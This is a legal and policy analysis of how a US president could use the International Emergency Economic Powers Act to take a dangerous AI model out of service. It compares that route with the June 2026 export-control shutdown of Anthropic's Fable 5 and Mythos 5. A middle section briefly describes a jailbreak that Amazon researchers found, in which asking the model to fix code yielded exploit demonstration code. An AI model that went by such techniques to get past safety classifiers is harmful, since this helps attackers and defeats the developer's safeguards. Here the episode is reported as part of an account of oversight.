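# Drafting an emergency economic powers order to stop a dangerous AI model

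## What the emergency statute allows, and the crisis used as the example

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a US law passed in 1977, lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad freeze property and forbid transactions in which foreigners have a stake. It is best known as the law behind economic sanctions. When a New York bank refuses a payment to a blacklisted arms dealer, it is usually because of an IEEPA order.

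The same power could in principle reach an AI company. An AI model is a very large file of numbers learned in training (its weights), and it does nothing until someone loads it onto enough chips and servers (compute). The company that runs the model and offers it to users is its operator. A president who wanted a dangerous model out of service within hours could sign an executive order (a "stop order") forbidding the dealings that keep it running. What the order could forbid, and whom it could bind, would depend on the wording of a statute that Congress wrote long before anyone sold access to a model.

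Congress meant those words as a restraint. It had passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917, for the First World War, and widened it in the 1930s to cover peacetime emergencies. Committees later found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years, and Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA a year later, as Casey, Rennack and Elsea recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024). The restraint proved fairly loose. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still in effect. The targets had also changed, from hostile governments to terrorist groups, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court.

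### From declaration to regulations

Under the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), the president first declares the emergency, then sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. No emergency power is available until the president also names the statutes that the government will act under. Neither act sets a waiting period between the declaration and the first prohibition.

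On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared an emergency over foreign-made equipment in the electricity grid. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) opens by citing IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act and section 301 of title 3, the general law that lets a president delegate functions to department heads. Those three citations are enough to meet the requirement to name the statutes being used and to prepare for the delegation.

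Section 1701 of IEEPA also requires a threat to the country's security, economy or foreign policy. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary", and its source must lie "in whole or substantial part" abroad. Security Affairs' *Trump Targets Foreign Technology in New U.S. Power Grid Security Order* quotes the president's finding on this point in the grid order, a single sentence that follows the statute nearly word for word. Congress did not define "substantial", so a threat with both domestic and foreign sources can qualify.

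The finding also limits the president, who can use the powers only against the declared threat. A new threat needs a new declaration, but a president can rely on an existing emergency if it covers the new problem. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad, and used it to make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. (President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025.) The 2015 declaration covers cyber activities that originate abroad or that people abroad direct. It does not clearly cover a model capable of attacks that nobody has yet launched, which is one reason to write a new declaration.

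The president delegates most of the work of a sanctions program to the Treasury, where the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes the rules and grants exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) counts 45 separate sets of Treasury sanctions regulations. Commerce handles export licensing, and the Justice Department prosecutes violations. The wording of the delegation matters a good deal for an order that has to work within hours, because it can spare officials from returning to the president for approval. When President George W. Bush confiscated Iraqi state property in 2003, he let the Treasury secretary act "without further approval, ratification, or other action of the President".

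Regulations usually follow an emergency order. The grid order took effect on the day it was signed, but the law firm Baker McKenzie points out that its core prohibitions are not self-executing. They apply to a transaction only after the energy secretary makes a determination about it, and the implementing rules are due within 120 days. That pace is sensible for replacing transformers, but the same design in a stop order would leave the model running until a cabinet secretary made a separate determination. IEEPA does not require that design. It lets the president act by "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and an order can contain a complete prohibition that applies from the moment of signing.

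Congress gets its information mostly afterwards. The president must consult it before acting "in every possible instance", a phrase that leaves room for real haste, and must then immediately send a report that covers five matters:

- the circumstances that call for the action
- why they amount to a threat of the required kind
- which powers the president is using, and for what
- why those actions are necessary
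- which foreign countries the actions concern, and why

Follow-up reports are due at least every six months, along with separate accounts of what the emergency has cost. These requirements don't delay the order, but someone has to draft the first report alongside it, because that report is due "immediately" and there is no time to work out the reasons later.

### The sentence that holds the power

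Section 1702(a)(1)(B), in the U.S. Code chapter titled *International Emergency Economic Powers*, lets the president stop activity involving certain property. It specifies what the president may do, what kind of property the power covers, and whose jurisdiction must apply.

The first element is a list of verbs for what the president may do: investigate, block during an investigation, regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) counts nine verbs, taking "direct" and "compel" separately, and reports the Supreme Court's holding that "regulate" does not include imposing tariffs. The verbs have roughly distinct uses in a stop order. "Prohibit" and "prevent" forbid a cloud company to go on supplying servers. "Direct and compel" can oblige the company to act, for example by ending jobs already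 running. "Regulate" supports licensing, in which the government forbids a class of dealings and then permits some of them on terms. "Nullify" and "void" undo a transaction's legal effect, which is of limited use because voiding a transfer of the model's weights does not delete the recipient's copy.

In sanctions practice, to "block" a person's property means to freeze it so that nobody under US jurisdiction may deal in it without a license. In 2001, Congress added the power to block property while an investigation is still under way, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. An official who suspects that property falls under an order can therefore freeze it before establishing the facts.

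These verbs apply to nearly anything one can do with property: acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing, exporting or dealing in it, or exercising any right over it. "Use" and "holding" are the useful words here, because running a model uses servers and weights, and a company that merely stores the file is holding it.

Freezing property does not change who owns it. A separate paragraph, 1702(a)(1)(C), allows the president to confiscate foreign property, but only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. Bush's Iraq order used this power. Outside such a conflict, the government can freeze a model's weights but cannot take title to them.

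The second element limits all of this to property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The two uses of "any" make the phrase very wide, and Congress neither defined "interest" nor set a minimum size for one. Section 1704 lets the president issue regulations that prescribe definitions, so the government can partly decide what counts as a foreign interest, but a definition that covered all property would erase the limit Congress wrote.

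The third element is jurisdiction. The dealing must be by a person subject to US jurisdiction or concern property subject to it, and either is enough. A server in Virginia meets the property condition no matter who owns it, and an American cloud company meets the person condition wherever the account holder lives. The order does not bind a foreign company that keeps a file on its own machine in its own country, because neither the company nor its property is subject to US jurisdiction.

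Section 1702(a)(2) also lets the president require any person to keep records and to hand over information under oath about the dealings an order covers, or about property in which a foreigner has or once had an interest. In a crisis over a model, the obvious first use is to find out who has copies of the weights and where those copies are.

### Two foreign tests

The order must meet two separate foreign requirements. Section 1701 requires that the threat come in substantial part from outside the United States. Under Section 1702, a foreigner must also have an interest in each piece of property the order covers, such as a server, a contract, or a copy of the weights.

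The president answers the question about the threat once, in the declaration, for the whole emergency, but the question about the property comes up again for every asset and every dealing. The answer to the second question depends on share registers, loan agreements and customer lists that the drafters of the order may never have seen.

The foreign-threat test and the foreign-property test must each be met separately. Suppose a hostile intelligence service is using an American model to attack American hospitals. The threat is foreign, but if Americans alone own the company, the servers and every contract involved, section 1702(a)(1)(B) gives the president no property to act on. Now suppose a US company has borrowed heavily from a Tokyo bank that holds a lien on its servers, but the danger arises from a training mistake in Ohio and affects only people in the United States. The lien gives the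 president property to act on, but there is no obvious foreign threat to declare. A government lawyer would look for one, perhaps in the foreign users who could exploit the flaw, and might well find it. That argument would have to appear in the declaration, because the Tokyo loan doesn't show that the threat is foreign.

### Exemptions, penalties and protection for those who obey

IEEPA does not let the president restrict four kinds of activity, directly or indirectly. The first two, ordinary travel and donations such as food, clothing and medicine meant to relieve suffering, matter little here. The president can still stop such donations on certain findings, for instance that they would seriously impair the response to the emergency. The third is personal communication that transfers nothing of value. The fourth is the import and export of information and informational materials. The most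 modern item on the statute's list of these materials is the CD-ROM, and it is uncertain whether the exception covers model weights. The answer affects how to draft any clause on transferring them.

It is unlawful to violate an order, to attempt or conspire to violate one, or to cause a violation. Section 1705 sets the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Agencies adjust the fixed figure for inflation, and OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) raised it to $377,700 from January 15, 2025. That amount still applies because the White House budget director cancelled the 2026 adjustment. The 2025 government shutdown had left statisticians without the October price index needed to calculate it, as Vought explains in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026).

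The maximum civil penalty is $377,700, a small sum for an AI company, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a cloud company kept performing a $40 million contract in breach of a stop order, its civil penalty on that contract could reach $80 million. Willful violations are crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. An executive deciding whether to ignore the order for a weekend would probably think about the prison term first. Since April 2024, the government has had ten years from the violation to bring a civil or criminal case, according to the current text of section 1705 in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title.

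A supplier that cuts off a customer without notice is normally in breach of contract, but section 1702(a)(3) of IEEPA protects suppliers that do so to comply with an order. Compliance discharges the conflicting obligation, to the extent of the compliance, and no court may hold a person liable for acts or omissions made in good faith in reliance on the order. A cloud company can therefore cut off a customer without notice and cite the order in its defense if the customer sues.

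However, the protection applies only "to the extent" that a supplier is complying with the order. If the supplier also closes the customer's payroll system, which the order doesn't cover, it has to rely on having acted in good faith. A more exact description of what must stop therefore makes an order safer to obey quickly. A foreign court applying foreign contract law also has no duty to honor an American immunity, which is a real worry for a company with data centers on three continents.

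### How an emergency ends

An emergency lasts one year unless the president renews it. To renew it, the president must send Congress a notice and publish it in the Federal Register during the 90 days before the anniversary. The president can end an emergency at any time by proclamation.

Congress can end a national emergency by joint resolution, and the National Emergencies Act puts that resolution on a fast track. Each house must meet every six months to consider a vote, a committee has 15 days to report a resolution, and the floor vote follows within three days. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto by the president who declared the emergency. The original act let Congress end an emergency without the president, but Congress amended it after the Supreme Court found that method unconstitutional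 in another case.

Emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade, and Casey and colleagues found that until 2023 Congress had never tried to terminate one. The oldest, over Iran, began in November 1979, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists a renewal in November 2025.

If the president lets the emergency lapse, pending proceedings and penalties for past violations survive, and the president can keep property frozen where foreign claims make that necessary. The ban on running the model otherwise ends with the emergency. Keeping a model out of service permanently under IEEPA would require a new notice every year, and later presidents may not share the first one's view of the danger.

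### The crisis and the three operators

In this invented example, a company serves an AI model to the public over the internet. Testing shows that the model can break into the networks of hospitals and power-grid companies with little human help. Officials show the company the results and ask it to withdraw the model, but the company declines. The president decides to sign a stop order. The order names the model, including its copies and close derivatives, which are together called the "designated model".

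The moment of signing is hour 0, and all later times count from it.

The operator's identity matters a great deal, so the example has three versions, each with a different operator. The model, the test results and the refusal are the same in all three.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Foreign | US, with foreign shareholders and lenders | US, with only US owners |
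| Where the model runs | Servers rented from a US cloud host | Servers rented from the same cloud host | Its own data center in the United States |
| Customers | In the United States and abroad | In the United States and abroad | In the United States only |
| Second copy of the weights | With an affiliate abroad | With an affiliate abroad | None |

IEEPA best suits the case of Operator A. The company behind the danger is foreign, and so is the owner of the weights on American machines. The order binds the American cloud host from hour 0, and the host can end the service without the operator's cooperation.

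Both tests are harder to meet for Operator B. The danger comes from an American company, so the threat finding has to rest on something else, such as the affiliate's copy or the foreign customers who could use the model to attack American hospitals. For the property test, a foreign customer's contract clearly involves a foreign interest, and so does a server on which a foreign lender holds a lien. It is much less clear that someone in Toronto who owns a few shares of the company has an interest in any particular server it rents or file it stores.

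Operator C's case may involve a foreign threat if foreign hackers are among those who want to misuse the model. But Operator C has no foreign shareholder, lender, customer or affiliate, and no outside cloud host that an order could instruct.

The affiliate's copy is a separate problem in the first two versions. It is out of service at hour 0 and stored on a machine in another country. The affiliate is a foreign company, and an American order does not bind it. If the cloud host shuts the model down at hour 1, the affiliate needs only enough compute to run the model again from its copy.

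## The case for stopping a model under IEEPA

Two policy papers from 2024 contain much of the published case for using IEEPA against a dangerous AI model. Both appeared about two years before June 2026, when the US government used export-control law to force two models out of public use. Because both papers survey everything the executive branch could do about AI, each has only a few paragraphs on IEEPA, and readers have to work out part of the argument from the statute itself.

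### The two papers

The more practical of them is *The White House*, a chapter of a June 2024 report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the policy group Governing for Impact. The chapter proposed that the National Security Council write a memorandum in advance describing how an AI system could become a national emergency, which criteria would trigger a response, and which legal powers would be available. It modeled this proposal on the National Response Plan, which the government developed after the September 11 attacks. Its examples of possible emergencies included trading programs that all sell the same asset at once and AI that makes biological weapons easier to build.

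The chapter has several suggestions for IEEPA. The president could freeze assets tied to AI technologies and to "countries of concern" that contribute to the crisis. The president could also sanction foreigners who steal American AI source code, using section 1708(b), a part of IEEPA that deals with economic espionage in cyberspace. Finally, the memorandum could explore a ban on transactions or payments related to "run away or dangerous AI models", which is very nearly a description of a stop order. (The authors tied that last idea to models that depend on foreign-made chips, an argument that matters most for a purely domestic company like Operator C.)

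The asset freeze and the espionage sanctions fit only some versions of the crisis. A freeze aimed at countries of concern might cover Operator A if it is Chinese, but if it is Canadian, the president needs another basis. Section 1708(b) fits a thief who has taken the weights, but not Operator B's foreign affiliate, which received its copy from its parent company.

The planning proposal would probably help a stop order more than any of these, because nobody drafts well once an emergency has begun. The proposal was to ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, for a published opinion on the possible responses. Officials could then settle the hard questions months ahead, and a cloud company's lawyers could read the answers before the order reached them. The proposal also called for the government to share its emergency plans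 with Congress and, where possible, the public. It did not address one drawback of sharing them, which is that an operator that knows the criteria for a stop order can move a copy of the weights abroad before meeting them.

The 2024 report offered these proposals for discussion and said each needed further vetting. When it came out, Axios added that agencies were already understaffed and that a future Republican administration could roll back their work. A Republican administration later used emergency-style powers against a model, and the Center was unhappy with how it did so. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model, and even that the June action may have been legitimate. But where the Center had once urged the White House to prepare its existing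 powers, the article asks Congress to create a better, temporary one, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. This change doesn't make the 2024 legal argument wrong, but it suggests how much the argument depends on trusting whoever signs the order.

The Institute for Law & AI's July 2024 memo is more cautious. It lists existing powers in descending order of likely relevance and puts IEEPA among five "particularly promising" ones. The others are the Defense Production Act, export controls, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers.

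A high place in that ranking is weak evidence that a stop order would survive a lawsuit. The ratings measure how likely the government is to use a power. The Institute declined to estimate the chances of success in court because those would depend on the details of each measure. It was also looking for ways to track and license advanced AI permanently, and it concluded that existing law could not support a complete system.

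The memo's main idea for IEEPA is to make transactions conditional on safety. A foreign company would have to follow safety and security measures before selling a model or subscriptions in the United States, and a US developer would have to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. A stop order would apply the same idea by prohibiting the transactions that keep the model running, and the government would license them again once the model passed an evaluation.

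Operator A sells into the United States and Operator B sells abroad, so the government could set conditions on their dealings. Operator C has no such dealings, so the idea does not extend to it. The Institute also made the whole proposal depend on open questions about IEEPA's exemptions, above all whether sending weights overseas counts as exporting exempt information.

### The argument from the statute

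The legal argument starts with the verb "prohibit" in section 1702, so a government lawyer doesn't have to infer the power to stop a model from a vaguer word. That explicit wording has become more important since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025) had described IEEPA as allowing the president to "regulate" or "prohibit" imports, and neither word refers to a tax. A defender of the stop order can accept the tariff ruling completely, because the order forbids dealings, which is what "prohibit" means.

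A court might still find IEEPA's wording too general under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive can decide something of vast economic or political importance. According to War on the Rocks, Legion LegalTech, a company that sued over the June 2026 shutdown, relies on that doctrine and argues that IEEPA could not have supported the government's action either. Stopping one model is a much smaller step than taxing the imports of whole countries, though it would look larger if several hundred million people used the model every week.

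Ball and Frazier (2026) are also skeptical, writing in *Kicking the Tires* that using IEEPA to put US companies through a government "review system" would stretch the law and that courts would likely not condone it. But they gave IEEPA only about two sentences, and they were writing about a standing requirement to vet new models before release. An emergency prohibition on one foreign company's model, backed by test results, is much easier to defend. Their objection does look right for an order against Operator C.

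Defenders of IEEPA can emphasize that the order also binds people other than the operator. Operator A has already refused to withdraw its model, and its engineers may all live abroad. The American cloud host didn't build the model and earns only rent from it, and American prosecutors can easily reach it. Under IEEPA, the government can legally require the host to stop hosting the model and protect it from the operator's claim for breach of contract.

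The president could also act through banks. Section 1702(a)(1)(A) lets the president prohibit payments through any bank to the extent that they involve a foreign interest. Blocking an operator's payments would make it harder to rent replacement servers after a shutdown, which is probably how the model would come back. It would not stop a running model within hours, because servers keep running while an invoice goes unpaid.

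IEEPA's criminal penalties help enforce the order. The operator lost nothing by declining an informal request, but a cloud executive with no particular attachment to the model is unlikely to risk prison for it.

Defenders also expect help from the courts, which have usually let the president decide whether an emergency exists. The tariff ruling doesn't undermine that expectation, because it depended on the meaning of the word "regulate". But the government could still lose on other grounds. When the first Trump administration tried to use IEEPA against TikTok in 2020, TikTok obtained a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops the government while a lawsuit continues. The Biden administration later withdrew the measures and the case ended. The Center for American Progress cites the episode as a warning. A preliminary injunction would be about as bad as a final defeat for an order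 meant to work within hours.

The main attraction of IEEPA is speed. An agency writing an ordinary regulation usually publishes a proposal, collects comments and then publishes a final version, while an IEEPA order can forbid something as soon as the president signs it. But recent presidents have applied IEEPA to technology several times, and the results were slow.

### How fast the technology orders worked

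| Executive order | Subject | Signed | Implementing rule took effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13873 | Communications technology linked to foreign adversaries | May 15, 2019 | March 22, 2021 | 22 months |
| 14105 | US investment in sensitive Chinese technology | August 9, 2023 | January 2, 2025 | Almost 17 months |
| 14117 | Transfers of bulk personal data and government-related data | February 28, 2024 | April 8, 2025 | Just over 13 months |

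Executive Order 13873 is the closest of the three to a stop order. It prohibits acquiring, importing, installing, dealing in or using communications technology in which a foreigner has an interest (Federal Register, 2019). It defines that technology to include software and services for processing data, which is broad enough to cover an AI model offered over the internet.

But the prohibition applies only after the commerce secretary determines that the technology comes from someone owned, controlled or directed by a "foreign adversary" and that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk of a kind the order lists. The secretary must consult nine other named officials before deciding. The order defined a foreign adversary by its conduct and did not name any, leaving that to later rules.

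Commerce had 150 days, until October 12, 2019, to publish those rules. It published a proposal on November 27, 2019, and an interim rule on January 19, 2021 (Baker McKenzie, *US Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule*, 2021). The interim rule took effect two months later (Morrison Foerster, *Biden Administration Carries Forward Trump Era Executive Order Scrutinizing Imports and Sales*, 2021). Commerce did not publish final procedures until December 2024, more than five and a half years after President Trump signed the order, and they took effect the following February (Department of Commerce, 2024).

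The emergency behind the order is still in force because the White House's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026) continued it for another year. But the order may be becoming less important in practice. Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that a run of new rules from the Federal Communications Commission raises serious questions about the future of the Commerce office that administers the order.

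Executive Order 14105 directed the Treasury to prohibit some American investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, and to require notice of others. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) sets out the AI part of the resulting rule. The rule bans covered investments in a company developing an AI system for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. It also bans them if the company's system took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, or more than 10^24 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

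Such a threshold is easy to check but measures danger poorly. The Treasury needed one because its rule had to cover systems that nobody had yet built. In the hospital and power-grid example, officials already have test results for one model and can name it in the order. The investment order would not stop that model, because it restricts only who may finance a developer. That order also rests on its own emergency, which needs a separate renewal every August.

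President Biden's Executive Order 14117 directed agencies to prohibit transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data and government-related data to countries of concern. It covered sales by data brokers and access gained through jobs and investments. The Justice Department wrote the main rule. The order expanded the 2019 communications-technology emergency, so the data rules depend on that emergency, which was renewed in May 2026.

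Defenders of IEEPA can fairly answer that the statute did not require these delays, which came from the subject of the orders and the way the drafters wrote them. All three orders regulated a whole field of commerce indefinitely, so someone had to work out which countries, products and deals they covered. Companies also needed to know how to comply while continuing their other business. A stop order concerns one model that the drafters can identify when they write it, and the main instruction to the cloud host fits in a sentence.

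I find nothing in the three orders that proves the opposite case, though.

None of these orders took a product out of service on the day the president signed it, so the claim that IEEPA can stop a technology within hours rests on the statute's text and ordinary sanctions practice.

The 2019 order still has wording worth borrowing. It applies to transactions pending when the president signed, and it overrides existing contracts, licenses and permits. It lets the secretary direct "the timing and manner of the cessation" of a prohibited transaction, which is useful when a host has to shut down one customer's servers without damaging another's. It also counts an interest in a contract for the technology or service as a foreign interest in property. That reading would help greatly with Operator B, whose foreign customers all have such contracts.

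The government might be able to use the 2019 emergency without declaring a new one if Operator A came from a country on Commerce's list of adversaries. Massey gives the 2024 list as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela. The commerce secretary would still have to make the determinations, and the order would not cover an operator from Canada or France.

### What the case has to prove

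For IEEPA to be the right tool, its defenders need to establish the following:

- **A foreign threat.** The president can truthfully trace a substantial part of the danger to a source abroad, even when an American company built the model.
- **A foreign interest in the right property.** Foreigners have a stake in the particular servers, contracts and payments that keep the model running. A stake somewhere in the operator's business may not be enough.
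- **No exemption for the model.** Weights, and the answers a model sends to its users, fall outside the protection for information and informational materials.
- **A complete prohibition at hour 0.** The cloud host can tell from the order alone what it must switch off, without waiting for a rule or a secretary's determination, and hospitals or others who need a short exception can get one quickly.
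- **Few enough copies.** Somebody under US jurisdiction still controls the compute or the weights. Massey notes that openly published models escape the existing investment and export rules because downloading one involves no transaction, and a model that anyone can download has no single host to instruct.
- **Survival in the first days of a lawsuit.** The order is narrow and well supported enough that a judge will not suspend it while the danger lasts.

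## The case for a different power, and the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has forced leading AI models offline once. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law, not IEEPA, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both were out of service within hours. Export-control law requires companies to get a license before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. None of the IEEPA technology orders worked nearly that fast, so anyone proposing an IEEPA stop order has to explain why the government shouldn't repeat what Commerce did.

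### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever put on a model. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

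Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's protections (a "jailbreak"). Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The administration then asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

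At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company, until further notice, to get a license to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg). "Foreign person" meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

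The requirement took effect immediately, with no grace period. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The worldwide shutdown was a side effect of Lutnick's letter, which restricted access by foreigners. Americans lost the models too because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. A company that already checked passports could have obeyed the letter in full and kept serving Americans. Any operator that expects a similar letter now has a reason to build such a check, so the next letter might leave a dangerous model available to a few hundred million Americans.

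Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organizations included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

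In return, Anthropic made continuing commitments that also covered future models, though the original letter had been about one jailbreak. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three promises from Lutnick's letter: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic published a longer list, which included giving the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, and a share of its compute for testing.

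### What the jailbreak showed

The two sides describe Amazon's finding very differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, called it grave. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out his account, in which a partner that both sides trusted had shown that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and used export controls only after it refused.

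Anthropic replied on June 12 that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. On June 30, the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. But by then Anthropic had tried the same task on other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese competitor, Kimi K2.7.

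The disagreement is mostly about how much Fable 5 added to what an attacker could already do. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, removing Fable 5 protects nobody from it. But Anthropic made that comparison itself, and it had a large financial stake in the result. The company also added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which now blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work.

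Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls. In July, he defended the letter to a House committee. He testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked about reports that a call from Jassy had prompted the letter, he answered that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members pressed him on who had evaluated them, he named another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

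According to Anthropic, researchers at that same center later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Commerce had treated as an emergency. A second agency reviewing the evidence on June 12 might have caught this, but it might also have delayed action by a day or two, which matters a lot if the danger is real.

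### How an "is informed" letter works

Most exporters learn whether they need a license by looking up their product on a published list. BIS can instead send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a license for a particular item. The requirement binds the company immediately, without a proposed rule or comment period. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

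The letter formally requires only that the company apply for a license, but in practice it works as a ban until BIS grants the license. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Kessler testified that BIS doesn't need their formal sign-off to issue the letter itself.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, allows a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

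The second ground, a provision about hostile military intelligence, fits badly because it was applied even to people like a Canadian nurse planning a vacation with Fable 5. Mayer Brown found that the models' hacking abilities gave the stated worry some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for applying those grounds to every foreign person, whatever the country or use. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Within a week, members of Congress asked about the same provision in a letter from Representative Liccardo's office (2026).

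Officials would have had good reasons to prefer this tool to IEEPA. President Trump did not have to declare an emergency, trace a threat from an American company's model to a foreign source, or report his reasons to Congress. Export controls depend on who receives a technology, and many foreigners were using the models, so the government did not have to find a foreign interest in Anthropic's servers. One cabinet secretary could sign the letter on a Friday afternoon. The letter was also confidential, whereas a public declaration of emergency would have looked odd ten days after the president had signed an order disclaiming any intention to license AI models.

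### Is using a model an export?

The biggest legal problem with the June letter is that Fable 5's weights never moved. When a user in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's computers produce an answer and send only that answer back.

Export law can apply even when technology stays in the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Letting an engineer from India open the weights at Anthropic's office probably counts as one. Someone who only chats with the model doesn't see the weights, the architecture or the source code.

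Harvard Law Review finds that BIS's past positions count against the government. In 2016, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In three advisory opinions cited by Mayer Brown, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed. In January, the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it had none.

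Commerce could point to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. If a rival could copy the model's abilities this way, access might slowly release the technology. In response, the Harvard essay compares models with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. That makes it hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should bring access to a model under the rule.

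The government could argue instead that a model's answers are exports. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks this theory is arguable. But it would support a control on dangerous answers, and would support a ban on the whole model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters worked. Lutnick's letter didn't mention answers or identify any controlled items that they would help someone build.

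Rozenshtein nevertheless called the government's framework "facially plausible", though his view is closer to the Harvard essay's than that phrase suggests. He was writing on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to infer the probable legal basis from Anthropic's description. He considered the weights a clean fit for export control but found it "far from clear" that remote use was an export at all. The Harvard essay drew on the letter itself, in which Lutnick applied the license requirement to the models as a whole. Both doubt that remote use is an export, which is the question that decides whether ordinary users could lose access. The customer who sued over the letter on June 23 makes much the same argument.

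### How the two powers compare

The Harvard essay also asks whether IEEPA would have served better, and concludes that it would have been "even shakier". IEEPA reaches further in some ways. It doesn't require an export, and OFAC's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud-based services, so nobody has to pretend that a chat session is a shipment. Against this, the essay raises three objections:

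- IEEPA's informational-materials exemption may protect the model or its answers.
- The 2019 emergency over communications technology, the obvious existing basis, targeted imports from foreign adversaries and fits an American company's exports poorly.
- OFAC has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

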